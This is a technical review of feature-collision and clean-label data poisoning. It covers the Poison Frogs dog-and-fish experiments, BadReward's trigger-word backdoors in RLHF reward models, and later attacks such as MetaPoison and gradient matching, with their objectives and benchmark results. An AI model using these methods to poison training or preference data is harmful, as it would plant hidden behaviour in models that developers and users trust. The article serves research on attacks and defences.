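# Feature-collision poisoning of reward models and classifiers

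## How a reward model learns, and what clean-label poisoning is

Feature-collision poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker takes an ordinary example, usually an image, and alters it so slightly that people still recognise the same thing and give it the same label. But the alteration greatly changes the output of the model's encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers. For example, an altered photograph of a dog can produce almost the same numbers as a photograph of one particular fish. A model that learns "dog" from the altered photograph may then classify the fish as a dog too.

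Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced feature-collision poisoning as an attack on image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), Duan, Yao and colleagues applied it to reward models, which learn from human judgements to score the output of other models. They named their attack BadReward. Developers use these scores to train image generators and chatbots, so an error in the scores can carry over into the model that people use.

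### Encoder, features and head

Classifiers and reward models commonly have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder φ turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features or embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space where inputs the model treats as similar lie close together. The head, the small last part of the network, turns the features into a class or a score. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the reward r(x) = w·φ(x). The network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked has 2,048 features per image. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a similar design for text reward models, in which a pretrained language model extracts the features and the head is typically a single linear layer.

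The head receives only the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same score, however different they look.

Most developers start from a pretrained encoder because training one from scratch costs too much. They then either freeze it and train only the head, or train both parts together. An attacker with a copy of a frozen encoder can compute in advance where an image will lie in feature space, and training won't change that position. Training the encoder as well moves the features, which may undo a collision that the attacker arranged beforehand. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) say in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that the attack fails once the feature extractor changes, but that is too strong a rule for attacks that use many altered images at once.

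Frozen encoders are used outside the laboratory. Shafahi and colleagues describe head-only training as common in industry where data are scarce. According to Duan and colleagues, most reward models for image generators use frozen or partly frozen encoders such as CLIP and BLIP, two openly available networks that relate pictures to text.

### Learning from preference pairs

A reward model is one kind of learned feedback model. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its output to train or filter another model. People find it hard to give an image or an answer a consistent mark out of ten, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two outputs, one of which an annotator has marked as better.

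To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that the preferred output wins at σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this as the standard recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3 therefore means little without the scores of other outputs.

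As an invented example, suppose an encoder has two features, the head has weights w = (0.9, 0.1), the preferred image has features (2, 1), and the rejected image has features (1, 2). The scores are 1.9 and 1.1, a difference of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model assigns a probability of about 69% to the annotator's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other image, the loss would have been 1.17.

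To lower the loss, training shifts w in the direction φ(preferred) − φ(rejected), in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer (here 31%). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (1.055, −0.055). The preferred image now scores about 2.06 and the rejected one about 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.28. Suppose a third image, which no annotator has compared with anything, has features (1.9, 1). Its score rises in the same step from 1.81 to 1.95 because its features lie close to those of the preferred image. A reward model would be useless on new outputs without this ordinary generalisation, and feature collision depends on the same effect.

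In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model generates texts or images, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the second model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual objective also penalises drift from the starting model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains for text and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) for images.

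### Changed labels and clean labels

NIST, the US standards institute, defines data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The simplest version is label flipping. An attacker who controls the labels and wants a certain fish classified as a dog can add the photograph of that fish to the training data with the label "dog", and the model will learn the wrong label by overfitting. But anyone who looks at the example will notice the mistake.

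In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them, and a careful person would call the labels correct. In preference data, the label is the annotator's choice between two outputs, so "clean" means that an honest annotator would pick the output the attacker wants picked.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what they aim to change. Some lower a model's overall accuracy, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics tend to reveal them. A targeted attack changes the model's output on one chosen input, the target x_t, or on a few such inputs, without changing its output on others. The attacker makes the poison x_p by slightly altering an ordinary example, the base x_b. Nobody has to alter the target, so the attack is relevant in settings such as a staffed security desk, where a person cannot put on a disguise in front of the camera.

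A backdoor attack, by contrast, ties the planted behaviour to a trigger, a word or pattern that switches it on in any input. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind, Gu and colleagues (2017) put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. NIST says backdoor attacks require control over test inputs as well as training data, since somebody has to apply the patch. This requirement is weaker for models that take prompts, because ordinary users can type the trigger themselves. Duan and colleagues, for example, chose common words such as "CEO" and "fruit" as triggers.

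Clean labels can be used with a single target, as in *Poison Frogs*, or with a trigger, as in the stricter version of BadReward.

### Why collisions exist

Feature-collision poisoning traces back to *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015), which did not concern training data. The paper showed that changes too small to notice can give an image the internal representation of a quite different image. Szegedy and colleagues had already altered images imperceptibly so that a network assigned them any class the researchers chose, and Tatu and colleagues had made arbitrary pairs of images look nearly identical to SIFT, a hand-designed set of image features, as *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) recounts. Sabour, Cao and colleagues were new in trying to match a deep network's whole internal representation.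 A particular image's features are a much smaller target than a class, which covers a large region of feature space and is easy to reach.

The procedure starts with two pictures, a source and a guide. It alters the source to bring its features, at a chosen layer of the network, as close as possible to the guide's, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed limit. Later papers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. Sabour and colleagues mostly set it to 10 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. On CaffeNet, a standard image classifier of the time, the altered picture's features at a layer near the output were on average 12% as far from the guide's as the source's had been. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network never assigned the altered picture to its source's class and assigned it to the guide's class in 95% of cases, although the procedure did not use class labels.

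Part of the explanation is that a CaffeNet input consists of 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours), while the layer in question has only 4,096. Many different pictures must therefore share nearly the same features, and someone who wants to reach a given set of features has far more numbers to adjust than conditions to meet. This difference alone does not guarantee that a solution lies close to the source, though.

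Small changes also add up when they all push the same way. If a single unit sums all 154,587 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shifting every input by 10/255 in the direction of its weight moves the sum by about 6,060. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 15. An attacker who has the encoder can compute which way to shift each pixel, but camera noise or compression would practically never produce that combination of shifts.

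This explanation is also incomplete, and Sabour and colleagues tested how far it goes. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture, which only adds up the effects of each change, and searched again. The resulting pictures got no closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, so the curvature of real networks must contribute a good deal. The counting argument is incomplete too. One early layer of CaffeNet has 186,624 outputs, more than there are inputs, yet with the same budget the search still cut the distance there to 66%. Networks with random weights were also vulnerable, and with one kind of random weights the ratio near the output was 12%, the same as in the trained network. The researchers took this as a sign that the architecture may be partly responsible, but left the true cause open.

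The search did not always work. With low-resolution pictures and handwritten digits, the researchers sometimes had to relax the limit until traces of the guide showed. With a version of CaffeNet further trained on photographic styles, the search often failed at the layer that had otherwise been easy. Collisions thus seem easy to produce for natural photographs and large general-purpose encoders, but this may not hold for every encoder and every kind of input.

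The altered pictures were not outliers in feature space. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs tested, the altered picture and its guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in the guide's class. A defender who searches the features for outliers would have little reason to examine such a picture unless its label made it suspicious.

### Who could place a poison, and what they must know

The attack in *Poison Frogs* also requires putting the altered picture into a training set under the original picture's correct label. The easiest route is the open web, where Shafahi and colleagues suggest an attacker could leave poisons and wait for a bot to scrape them. They also suggest that an attacker could reach a spam filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation. NIST gives the example of malware databases, which accept files from anyone and label them using anti-virus software.

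An attacker's route into preference data is less certain. Duan and colleagues assume that a contributor to a crowdsourcing project can submit pairs of images for others to judge, and they say that they have not verified this part of their threat model. In the dataset they train on, the images came from 19 image generators and human annotators scored them. A worker who can only score images cannot add a poisoned one.

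Cinà and colleagues cite two cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, both crude and neither involving a feature collision. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users. In the other, a group of extremists submitted falsely labelled pictures to influence Google's image search.

The attacker must usually also know the encoder, because the search for a collision uses it. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model and its parameters but has never seen the training data. NIST calls this a gray-box attack, between white-box (full knowledge) and black-box (almost none). The assumption is fairly reasonable for encoders that developers download from public sources, such as CLIP and BLIP, but much less so for a company's private encoder. An attacker without access could build the collision on a similar network and hope that it transfers. Early evidence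 for this was mixed. When Sabour and colleagues showed their altered pictures to networks other than the one used in the search, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause an error, but a poison's encoding has to be close to that of one particular target.

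## One poisoned image against a frozen network

If the encoder is frozen and the attacker has a copy of it, a single poisoned image can be enough to change how the trained model classifies a chosen image. Koh and Liang showed this in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Biggio and colleagues had poisoned a much simpler classifier of handwritten digits in 2012, but they had to alter the training images visibly. Koh and Liang's changes were invisible, and they succeeded on 57% of the images they targeted. A year later, *Poison Frogs* used a simpler method on the same task and succeeded on every target.

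The task was to tell dogs from fish in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Both teams used a pretrained InceptionV3, a standard image-recognition network. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on 900 pictures of each animal.

### Koh and Liang's attack

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate how much a fitted model depends on each data point without refitting the model. Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain predictions by tracing them back to training examples. But anyone who can calculate how a training image affects a prediction can also calculate how to alter the image to change the prediction.

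Suppose the attacker makes a small change δ to the pixels of one of n training images. The loss on the target then changes by approximately

−(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ J δ.

Here J δ is the change in the image's pull on the head's weights during training. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the change in pull into a movement of the weights. The weights move little in directions where many other training images constrain them. The vector g converts this movement into a change in the target's loss.

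To build a poison, Koh and Liang shifted each pixel a little in the direction that raised the target's loss, retrained the head, and repeated this for 100 rounds. They kept every pixel close enough to its original value to round to the same 8-bit number. The clean head had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Targeting each of those 591 separately, they flipped 335 (57%) by altering one training image per target, 77% by altering two, and all but one by altering ten.

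These figures come from attacking each test image separately, but one poison can affect several. Koh and Liang also altered a single training image to attack 30 photographs of Koh's dog, and the predicted class changed for 16 of them. The altered image was unusual because it showed both a dog and a fish, and the head's confidence had been lower on it than on any other training image.

The altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in feature space they moved by about as much as that average distance. Koh and Liang did not choose where in feature space the images would end up.

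### The collision objective

Shafahi and colleagues chose the landing place and left out the influence calculation. Their attacker looks for a picture that has the target's features and the base's appearance:

x_p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the picture and those of the target. The second is the squared pixel distance between the picture and the base, weighted by β. A very large β would keep the picture nearly identical to the base, so it would never reach the target's features. If β were 0, nothing would keep the picture looking like the base, and a careful person might no longer give it the base's label.

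The search starts from the base and alternates between two steps. A forward step changes the pixels so that the features move towards the target's. It is ordinary gradient descent with step size λ, and it ignores the base:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖².

A backward step then pulls the result part of the way back towards the base, by taking a weighted average of the two pictures:

x = (x̂ + λβ x_b) / (1 + λβ).

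If λβ is 0.25, for instance, the new image is 80% x̂ and 20% base. Neither step uses the training data or the head, whereas Koh and Liang's attacker needs the training set to compute H and to retrain after each round.

Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the features of poison and target came within 3 units of each other. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images. They report that any base worked, but that the search took fewer rounds with higher-resolution bases, as the counting argument for collisions would suggest.

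The pixel term discourages large changes but sets no limit on any one pixel. In a variant, Shafahi and colleagues dropped the term and clipped every pixel to within 2 of its original value, on a 0 to 255 scale. This is very close to the search that Sabour and colleagues ran in 2015. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, treats the attack in *Poison Frogs* as the first of a family of collision attacks and describes such attacks as well suited to models that start from a pretrained encoder.

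### Why the target takes the poison's label

For example, the target might be a fish and the base a dog. A head trained only on clean data would classify the poison as a fish, because the poison has the features of a fish. But the poison is labeled "dog" in the training set, so classifying it as a fish gives a high loss, and training changes the head's weights until the poison falls on the dog side of the decision boundary. The target is not in the training set, so no loss term keeps it on the fish side.

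A short calculation shows how close the two must be. Let the head compute the score s(x) = w·φ(x) + c, where c is a constant and a positive score means "dog". Call the poison's score after training its margin, m. The target's score is

s(x_t) = m − w·(φ(x_p) − φ(x_t)) ≥ m − ‖w‖·‖φ(x_p) − φ(x_t)‖.

The inequality holds because the product w·d cannot exceed the length of w times the length of d. If m = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and the distance is 0.3, the target scores at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is positive, so the head classifies the fish as a dog.

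Geometrically, the bound means that the target is certain to take the poison's label if it lies closer to the poison than the decision boundary does. The boundary is the set of points with score zero, and its distance from the poison is m/‖w‖, which is 0.5 in the example. The number of real fish nearby doesn't matter, as long as the trained head still places the poison at that distance from the boundary.

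The attacker controls only one of the three quantities, the distance between poison and target. The other two, m and w, come from training, which the attacker does not see. But the bound assumes the worst case, in which the gap between poison and target points exactly along w. A gap in a random direction among 2,048 features would typically change the score by about 1/45 as much, or 0.013 instead of 0.6. The true effect probably lies between these values. The search starts from a dog, so the remaining gap may well point towards the dogs, a direction to which the head is especially sensitive.

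If the stopping rule allows a distance of 3 units, the bound guarantees success only if the boundary ends up more than 3 units from the poison. The attack can still succeed with a smaller margin, depending on the direction of the gap.

### Dogs against fish

Shafahi and colleagues first removed from the test data any picture that also appeared in the training data, because the same picture might otherwise have served as both base and target, making the attack trivial. This left 698 dogs and 401 fish. Each of these 1,099 pictures served once as the target, with a test picture of the other species as the base. For each attack, they added one poison to the 1,800 clean training images, set the head's weights to random values and trained the head for 100 passes through the data.

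The head misclassified the target in all 1,099 trials. Its median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, so most targets ended up far from the boundary. A clean head, with 99.5% accuracy, would have misclassified five or six of these targets anyway, but that hardly affects the result.

Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. On this test set, 0.2 points is about two pictures, one of which may be the target itself. A developer who checked the model's accuracy would see nothing unusual. Shafahi and colleagues add that screening each training example by its effect on accuracy would not catch the poison either.

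The collision attack's 100% success rate is not directly comparable with Koh and Liang's 57%. Shafahi and colleagues describe the earlier attack as limited to changes of 2 out of 255 per pixel, and their clipped variant still succeeded 100% of the time under that limit. But Koh and Liang describe a tighter limit, under which the altered picture must still round to the original 8-bit values. Some of the difference in success rates may therefore come from the larger changes. The tighter limit is not very realistic, however, because saving such a picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes. The collision attack also succeeded without the training data, which matters more to an attacker outside the developer's organisation.

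Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and poisoned heads. The decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. They conclude that the attack may work even if the developer's training settings are poor. Some of the rotation may not be due to the poison, though, because two heads trained on the same clean data from different random weights can also end up at an angle.

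The accuracy hardly changed even though the boundary turned by 23 degrees, which in two dimensions would probably put many dogs and fish on the wrong side. With 2,048 features and only 1,800 clean training images, there are at least 248 independent directions in feature space in which none of those images has any component. The head can add weight along these directions without changing the score of any clean training image. If the poison has a component there, its score can rise a great deal, and the target's score rises with it because its features are nearly the same. Koh and Liang had noticed something similar in their own attack, which pushed the altered image in a direction where the training data varied little and so made the head overfit.

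### When the head cannot fit the poison

Shafahi and colleagues attribute their 100% success rate to the size of their training set and warn that it is not possible in general. The head had 2,048 weights and 1,801 examples to fit. If each example sets one condition on the weights, there are more unknowns than equations, and some choice of weights satisfies every condition as long as no image appears twice. The loss of a single linear layer is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In all their experiments, the head classified every training image correctly, including the poison, so m in the bound was always positive.

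They also tried three classes, adding 900 cats, and the attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets. A three-class head has 6,144 weights, and they argue that overfitting remains certain as long as the examples do not outnumber the weights. But an exact fit is guaranteed only up to 2,048 examples, because each example sets a condition on all three class scores. The head fitted all 2,700 examples anyway, probably because correct classification requires only that the right class score highest, not that each score take an exact value.

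If the head cannot fit the poison, the collision works against the attacker. The scores of poison and target can differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between them. Suppose the poison ends up on the fish side with m = −1, while ‖w‖ is still 2 and the distance 0.3. The target's score then lies between −1.6 and −0.4, so the head must classify it correctly as a fish. A closer collision would narrow this range, and at distance zero the target gets exactly the poison's score. If m is between −0.6 and 0.6, the bound doesn't determine which side the target falls on.

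A poison can fail when its features are too close to those of many correctly labelled images. Suppose nine real fish and one poison labelled "dog" have features so similar that the head must give all ten the same score. The usual logistic loss is then lowest when the head assigns each a 10% probability of being a dog, which is the share of "dog" labels among them. The head therefore misclassifies the poison and still classifies the target as a fish. The attacker would need more than nine poisons to reverse this. By the same reasoning, a target with few close neighbours is easier to attack, and Shafahi and colleagues suggest that a clever attacker would choose such outliers.

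A two-dimensional drawing in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) shows that a poison can be the target's nearest neighbour and yet fail against a linear head, which draws one boundary for all the data. In the drawing, two poisons lie closer to the target than any other training point does, but the best linear classifier still gets the target right. This can happen because the classifier misclassifies the poisons or because its boundary passes between them and the target.

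Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how well the original result generalizes. They kept the encoder frozen and gave the attacker a copy, but changed nearly everything else. They used a ResNet-18 encoder and small images from CIFAR-10's ten classes, and drew targets and bases at random. The 2,500 training images included 25 poisons, each within 8/255 of its base. Even with that many poisons instead of one, feature collision succeeded in only 22% of 100 trials (an appendix gives 16%). On TinyImageNet, the rate was 49% with 250 poisons.

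The attack succeeded more often with more poisons. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 23% with 50 poisons, 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But the training set held only 250 images of each class, so an attacker with 250 poisons has replaced the entire base class. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 in 250 a large budget for a realistic attack.

The failure rate of nearly 80% is unlikely to be mainly due to heads that could not fit the poisons. ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so an exact fit to 2,500 images is not guaranteed. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained heads on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images with the same encoder, the heads classified 99.98% of their training images correctly, missing about one image for every two heads. Poisons are harder to fit than ordinary images, so the heads may still have misclassified some of them.

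The distance between poison and target probably mattered as well. During training, the researchers randomly cropped and mirrored the images, as developers commonly do, including the poisons. A collision depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, so a mirrored poison may have quite different features. The images were also tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, or six per ResNet-18 feature, compared with about 131 per feature for InceptionV3's usual input. The benchmark changed all of this at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

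Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as training sets grow. This seems right for a single poison, since its share of the training loss shrinks. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisons at 1% of the data and increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images, the success rate moved between 10% and 23% without a clear trend.

Researchers still test new defences against feature collision. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) did so with 500 poisons among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials, depending on the perturbation budget. Each setting had 20 trials, so the lowest rate amounts to three successes, and a defence that reduces it to zero has prevented only three misclassifications.

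## Why retraining the whole network weakens the attack

A single poison works against a frozen encoder because the poison's features stay where the attacker put them. If developers also train the encoder, as is usual for reward models that score text, training can undo the collision. When Shafahi and colleagues tested this case in *Poison Frogs*, a single poison failed, but about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, succeeded in more than half of the trials.

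### One poison against a network that can change

Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a small, 192-feature version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The network already classified every training image correctly, but only 74.5% of new ones. They added the poison to the same training set and trained all layers for ten more passes at a very low learning rate. The attacker therefore knew the starting weights for this last round. Schwarzschild and colleagues later objected that this is not transfer learning in the usual sense, because both rounds used the same images.

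The target was an airplane and the base was a frog. Before retraining, the poison's features overlapped with the target's, so the search for a collision had worked. After retraining, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, while the target's were still among those of the airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved, whereas it had turned by 23 degrees on average when the encoder was frozen.

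Some of the difference in rotation may come from the training settings. In the frozen experiment, the head started from random weights and had a learning rate of 0.01, about 540 times higher than when the whole network was retrained. But the retrained network classified the poison correctly with almost the same boundary as before, so the poison's features must have moved. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the collision exploited flaws in the early layers' filters, and that retraining corrected these flaws.

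### Why training separates the poison from the target

A short calculation shows why the target no longer follows the poison. Let s(x) = w·φ(x) be the score, with positive values meaning "frog", and let g(x) list how much s(x) changes per unit change in each trainable weight. A small training step on the poison then raises the two scores by approximately

poison: k · g(x_p)·g(x_p)

target: k · g(x_t)·g(x_p),

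where k depends on the step size and on how badly the network still misjudges the poison.

If the encoder is frozen, only the head's weights are trainable, and g(x) is φ(x). The poison and the target have nearly the same features, so training on the poison raises both scores by nearly the same amount. If the encoder is trained too, g(x) also has an entry for every weight in the earlier layers. The first layer multiplies its weights by pixel values, so its entries depend on what the picture looks like, and the poison still looks like a frog. The poison and the target are much less similar in these entries.

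Suppose, for example, that both scores start at −5. The head contributes 1 to each of the two products above, while the earlier layers contribute 4 to the poison's and 0.5 to the target's. The poison's score then rises by 5 for every 1.5 that the target's rises. When the poison's score reaches +5, the target's has reached only −2, so the network still correctly classifies the target as an airplane. With a frozen encoder, both scores would have reached +5.

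The attack needs an encoder that gives the poison and the target similar features, but training lowers the loss by separating them. Shafahi and colleagues call these two objectives "mutually opposed". The training set also contains thousands of real airplanes, which keep the region around the target on the airplane side of the decision boundary.

### Fifty bases and a faint copy of the target

Their first remedy was to blend the target into the base before searching for the collision:

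x_b ← γ x_t + (1 − γ) x_b.

"Poison Frogs!" blends the target image into each base image at an opacity γ of 20% or 30%, which it calls watermarking. At 30%, a pixel with brightness 100 in the base and 200 in the target becomes 130. The early layers then receive part of the target with every poison, so a change to their weights that moves the poison in feature space is more likely to move the target too.

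The second remedy was to use many poisons, each made from a different base. Suppose each poison's gradient has a part shared with the target and a part specific to its base. Over 50 poisons, the shared parts add up to 50 times the size of one. If the base-specific parts point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about seven times the size of one (the square root of 50). Real frog pictures resemble each other, so these parts will cancel less completely. But if all 50 poisons come from the same base, the base-specific parts do not cancel at all, and the network can learn to recognise that one altered picture.

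When the attack worked, the target's features moved with the poisons into the base class region, while the boundary again turned by only fractions of a degree. With a frozen encoder, the target changes class because the boundary moves while the target's features stay in place.

The researchers tried between 1 and 70 poisons, with 30 random targets for each number, and the success rate rose with the number of poisons. A trial succeeded only if the network gave the target the base's class. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the network classified birds as dogs in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53%. The attack worked better at 30% opacity than at 20%.

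The attack succeeded more often on outliers. Shafahi and colleagues targeted the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded on 70% of them, 17 points more than on random airplanes. With only 50 trials on outliers and 30 on random airplanes, the gap could still be due to chance.

They also left out one ingredient at a time. The attack failed without the blend, without the collision search, and when all 50 poisons used the same base. They illustrate this with one airplane, which the clean network classified with only about 70% confidence, so it is weak evidence that every ingredient is always necessary. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack under the same conditions in *MetaPoison*, and it also failed without the blend.

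### Whether a 30% blend is still a clean label

A 30% blend changes a picture far more than the frozen-encoder attack did. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues limits changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel. A 30% blend stays within this limit only where base and target differ by fewer than 27 levels.

Judging by eye, Shafahi and colleagues say that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still label the frogs correctly with the airplane blended in at 30% opacity, but that the airplane becomes noticeable at 50%. They concede that the poisons for airplane targets do not always look clean, and say that the dogs with a bird blended in look better. But they argue that a labeller does not know the target or see all the poisons side by side.

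Others are stricter. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) treat blending as separate from clean-label poisoning and consider it easy to detect. Schwarzschild and colleagues print a collision poison made from a cat image and call the result unrecognisable.

Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered the image but kept its label. But this figure covers such attacks in general, and a visible ghost of an airplane may be easier to spot than a change of a few brightness levels.

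If a clean label only means that a careful person would still call the label correct, most 30% blends probably qualify, since a frog with a faint airplane over it is still a frog. But the picture is no longer inconspicuous. Averaging the 50 poisons would also reveal the airplane, because the frogs would blur together while the airplane kept its 30% strength. To do this, a defender would first have to know which 50 of about 5,000 frog pictures to average.

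Shafahi and colleagues suggest a less suspicious way to include the target in a poison image. An attacker could place the airplane in the sky behind the frog or, to make a system mistake Bob for Alice, add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. The label would be correct and the scene plausible, but the target would be visible in the poison image.

### Attacks that aim at the effect of training

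Later attacks on networks in which every layer is trained did not require the poison and target to share features. Instead, attackers searched for poisons that would push the weights in the direction they wanted during training.

Huang, who had also worked on *Poison Frogs*, and his colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as

X_p = the poisons that minimise L(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)).

Here y_adv is the class the attacker wants for the target, L is the loss for that class, and θ*(X_p) are the network's weights after training on the clean data and the poisons. Solving this exactly would require backpropagating through an entire training run every time the attacker adjusts the pixels, which is impractical for deep networks.

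MetaPoison simulates only two training steps. The attacker takes a partly trained network, trains it for two ordinary steps on data that include the poisons, and measures the loss on the target. The attacker then works backwards through both steps to calculate how to change the poisons' pixels to lower that loss. Poisons made with a single network were useless against others, so Huang and colleagues used 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights.

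With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40% to 90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Collision poisons never succeeded, however many were used. Under the fine-tuning conditions of *Poison Frogs*, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons, and it also worked without the blend. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features in one successful attack, the poisons were not on the target or among the other images of the target's class, so a poison can change the target's predicted class without colliding with it.

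The attack also had some success against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture and training settings the researchers did not know. When they uploaded data with 0.5% of the images poisoned, the resulting models misclassified the target as intended in more than 15% of cases.

MetaPoison is expensive. Geiping and colleagues put its cost on CIFAR-10 at the equivalent of almost 8,900 passes through the training data. Their own method, gradient matching, needs only one trained network and no look-ahead. It minimises

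B = 1 − cos( ∇L(x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇L(x_p, y_p) ),

where the gradients are taken with respect to all the network's weights, the sum runs over all poisons, and y_p is the poison's own, correct label. The first gradient is the one that training would follow if the attacker could add the target itself with the wrong label. If the poisons' combined gradient points the same way, an ordinary training step on the poisons also moves the target towards the wrong class. A collision brings about this agreement only in the last layer, whereas gradient matching seeks it in every layer at once.

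Geiping and colleagues prove that the target's loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough and the gradient of the training loss stays aligned with the gradient of the target's loss. But the search aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and a network trained from scratch passes through many others. In a test with ResNet-18, the average alignment still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

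The random crops and mirroring that developers apply to images during training also weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, they reduced its success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same kind of random changes while searching for poisons, the rate rose back to 91%.

In their main result, the researchers altered 0.05% of ImageNet's more than one million training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the target as intended 80% of the time. Producing the poisons took less than four GPU hours, while the researchers estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days.

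### Collisions in the common benchmark

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the collision attack on networks trained from scratch, allowing 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They made the poisons with a ResNet-18 and ran 100 trials on each of three kinds of network. The attack succeeded in four of the 300 trials (1.33%), hardly more than ordinary errors would produce. A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of test images, so about 0.6% would end up in any given wrong class if the errors were spread evenly over all nine. On TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded in one of 25 trials.

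Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target's features with those of many poisons, succeeded in only 2.33% of trials on CIFAR-10 but 44% on TinyImageNet. So attacks based on features can sometimes work even when the network starts from random weights.

A comparison by Geiping and colleagues supports this. They replaced the gradient-matching formula in their method with the collision objective and kept the rest, including its robustness to random crops. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the collision objective succeeded in 1.25% of cases and gradient matching in 90%. Against a small six-layer network, the rates were 52.5% and 86%. The small network may be easier to attack because it has fewer ways to separate the poisons from the target, but the researchers also allowed pixel changes twice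 as large in that test, so the cause is uncertain.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning experiment from *Poison Frogs*, with 50 poisons and a 30% blend, and then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Success rate of the collision attack |
|---|---|
| Original set-up, random classes | 92% |
| Airplane targets and frog bases only | 80% |
| Network pretrained with another optimiser (SGD), normalised data, and random crops and flips | 51% |
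| Target mirrored after the attack | 7% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8/255 | 7% |
| ResNet-18 instead of the small AlexNet | 4% |

The attack succeeded 80% of the time for airplanes and frogs, compared with 53% in the original paper, perhaps partly because Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for 20 passes instead of ten. The low rates further down the table matter more for judging the attack. A developer would be more likely to use a ResNet-18 than the small AlexNet, and with that one change the attack almost always failed, even though the attacker still knew the starting weights and used the blend. The pixel limit rules out most of the blend, so the fall to 7% fits the finding that the attack depends on blending.

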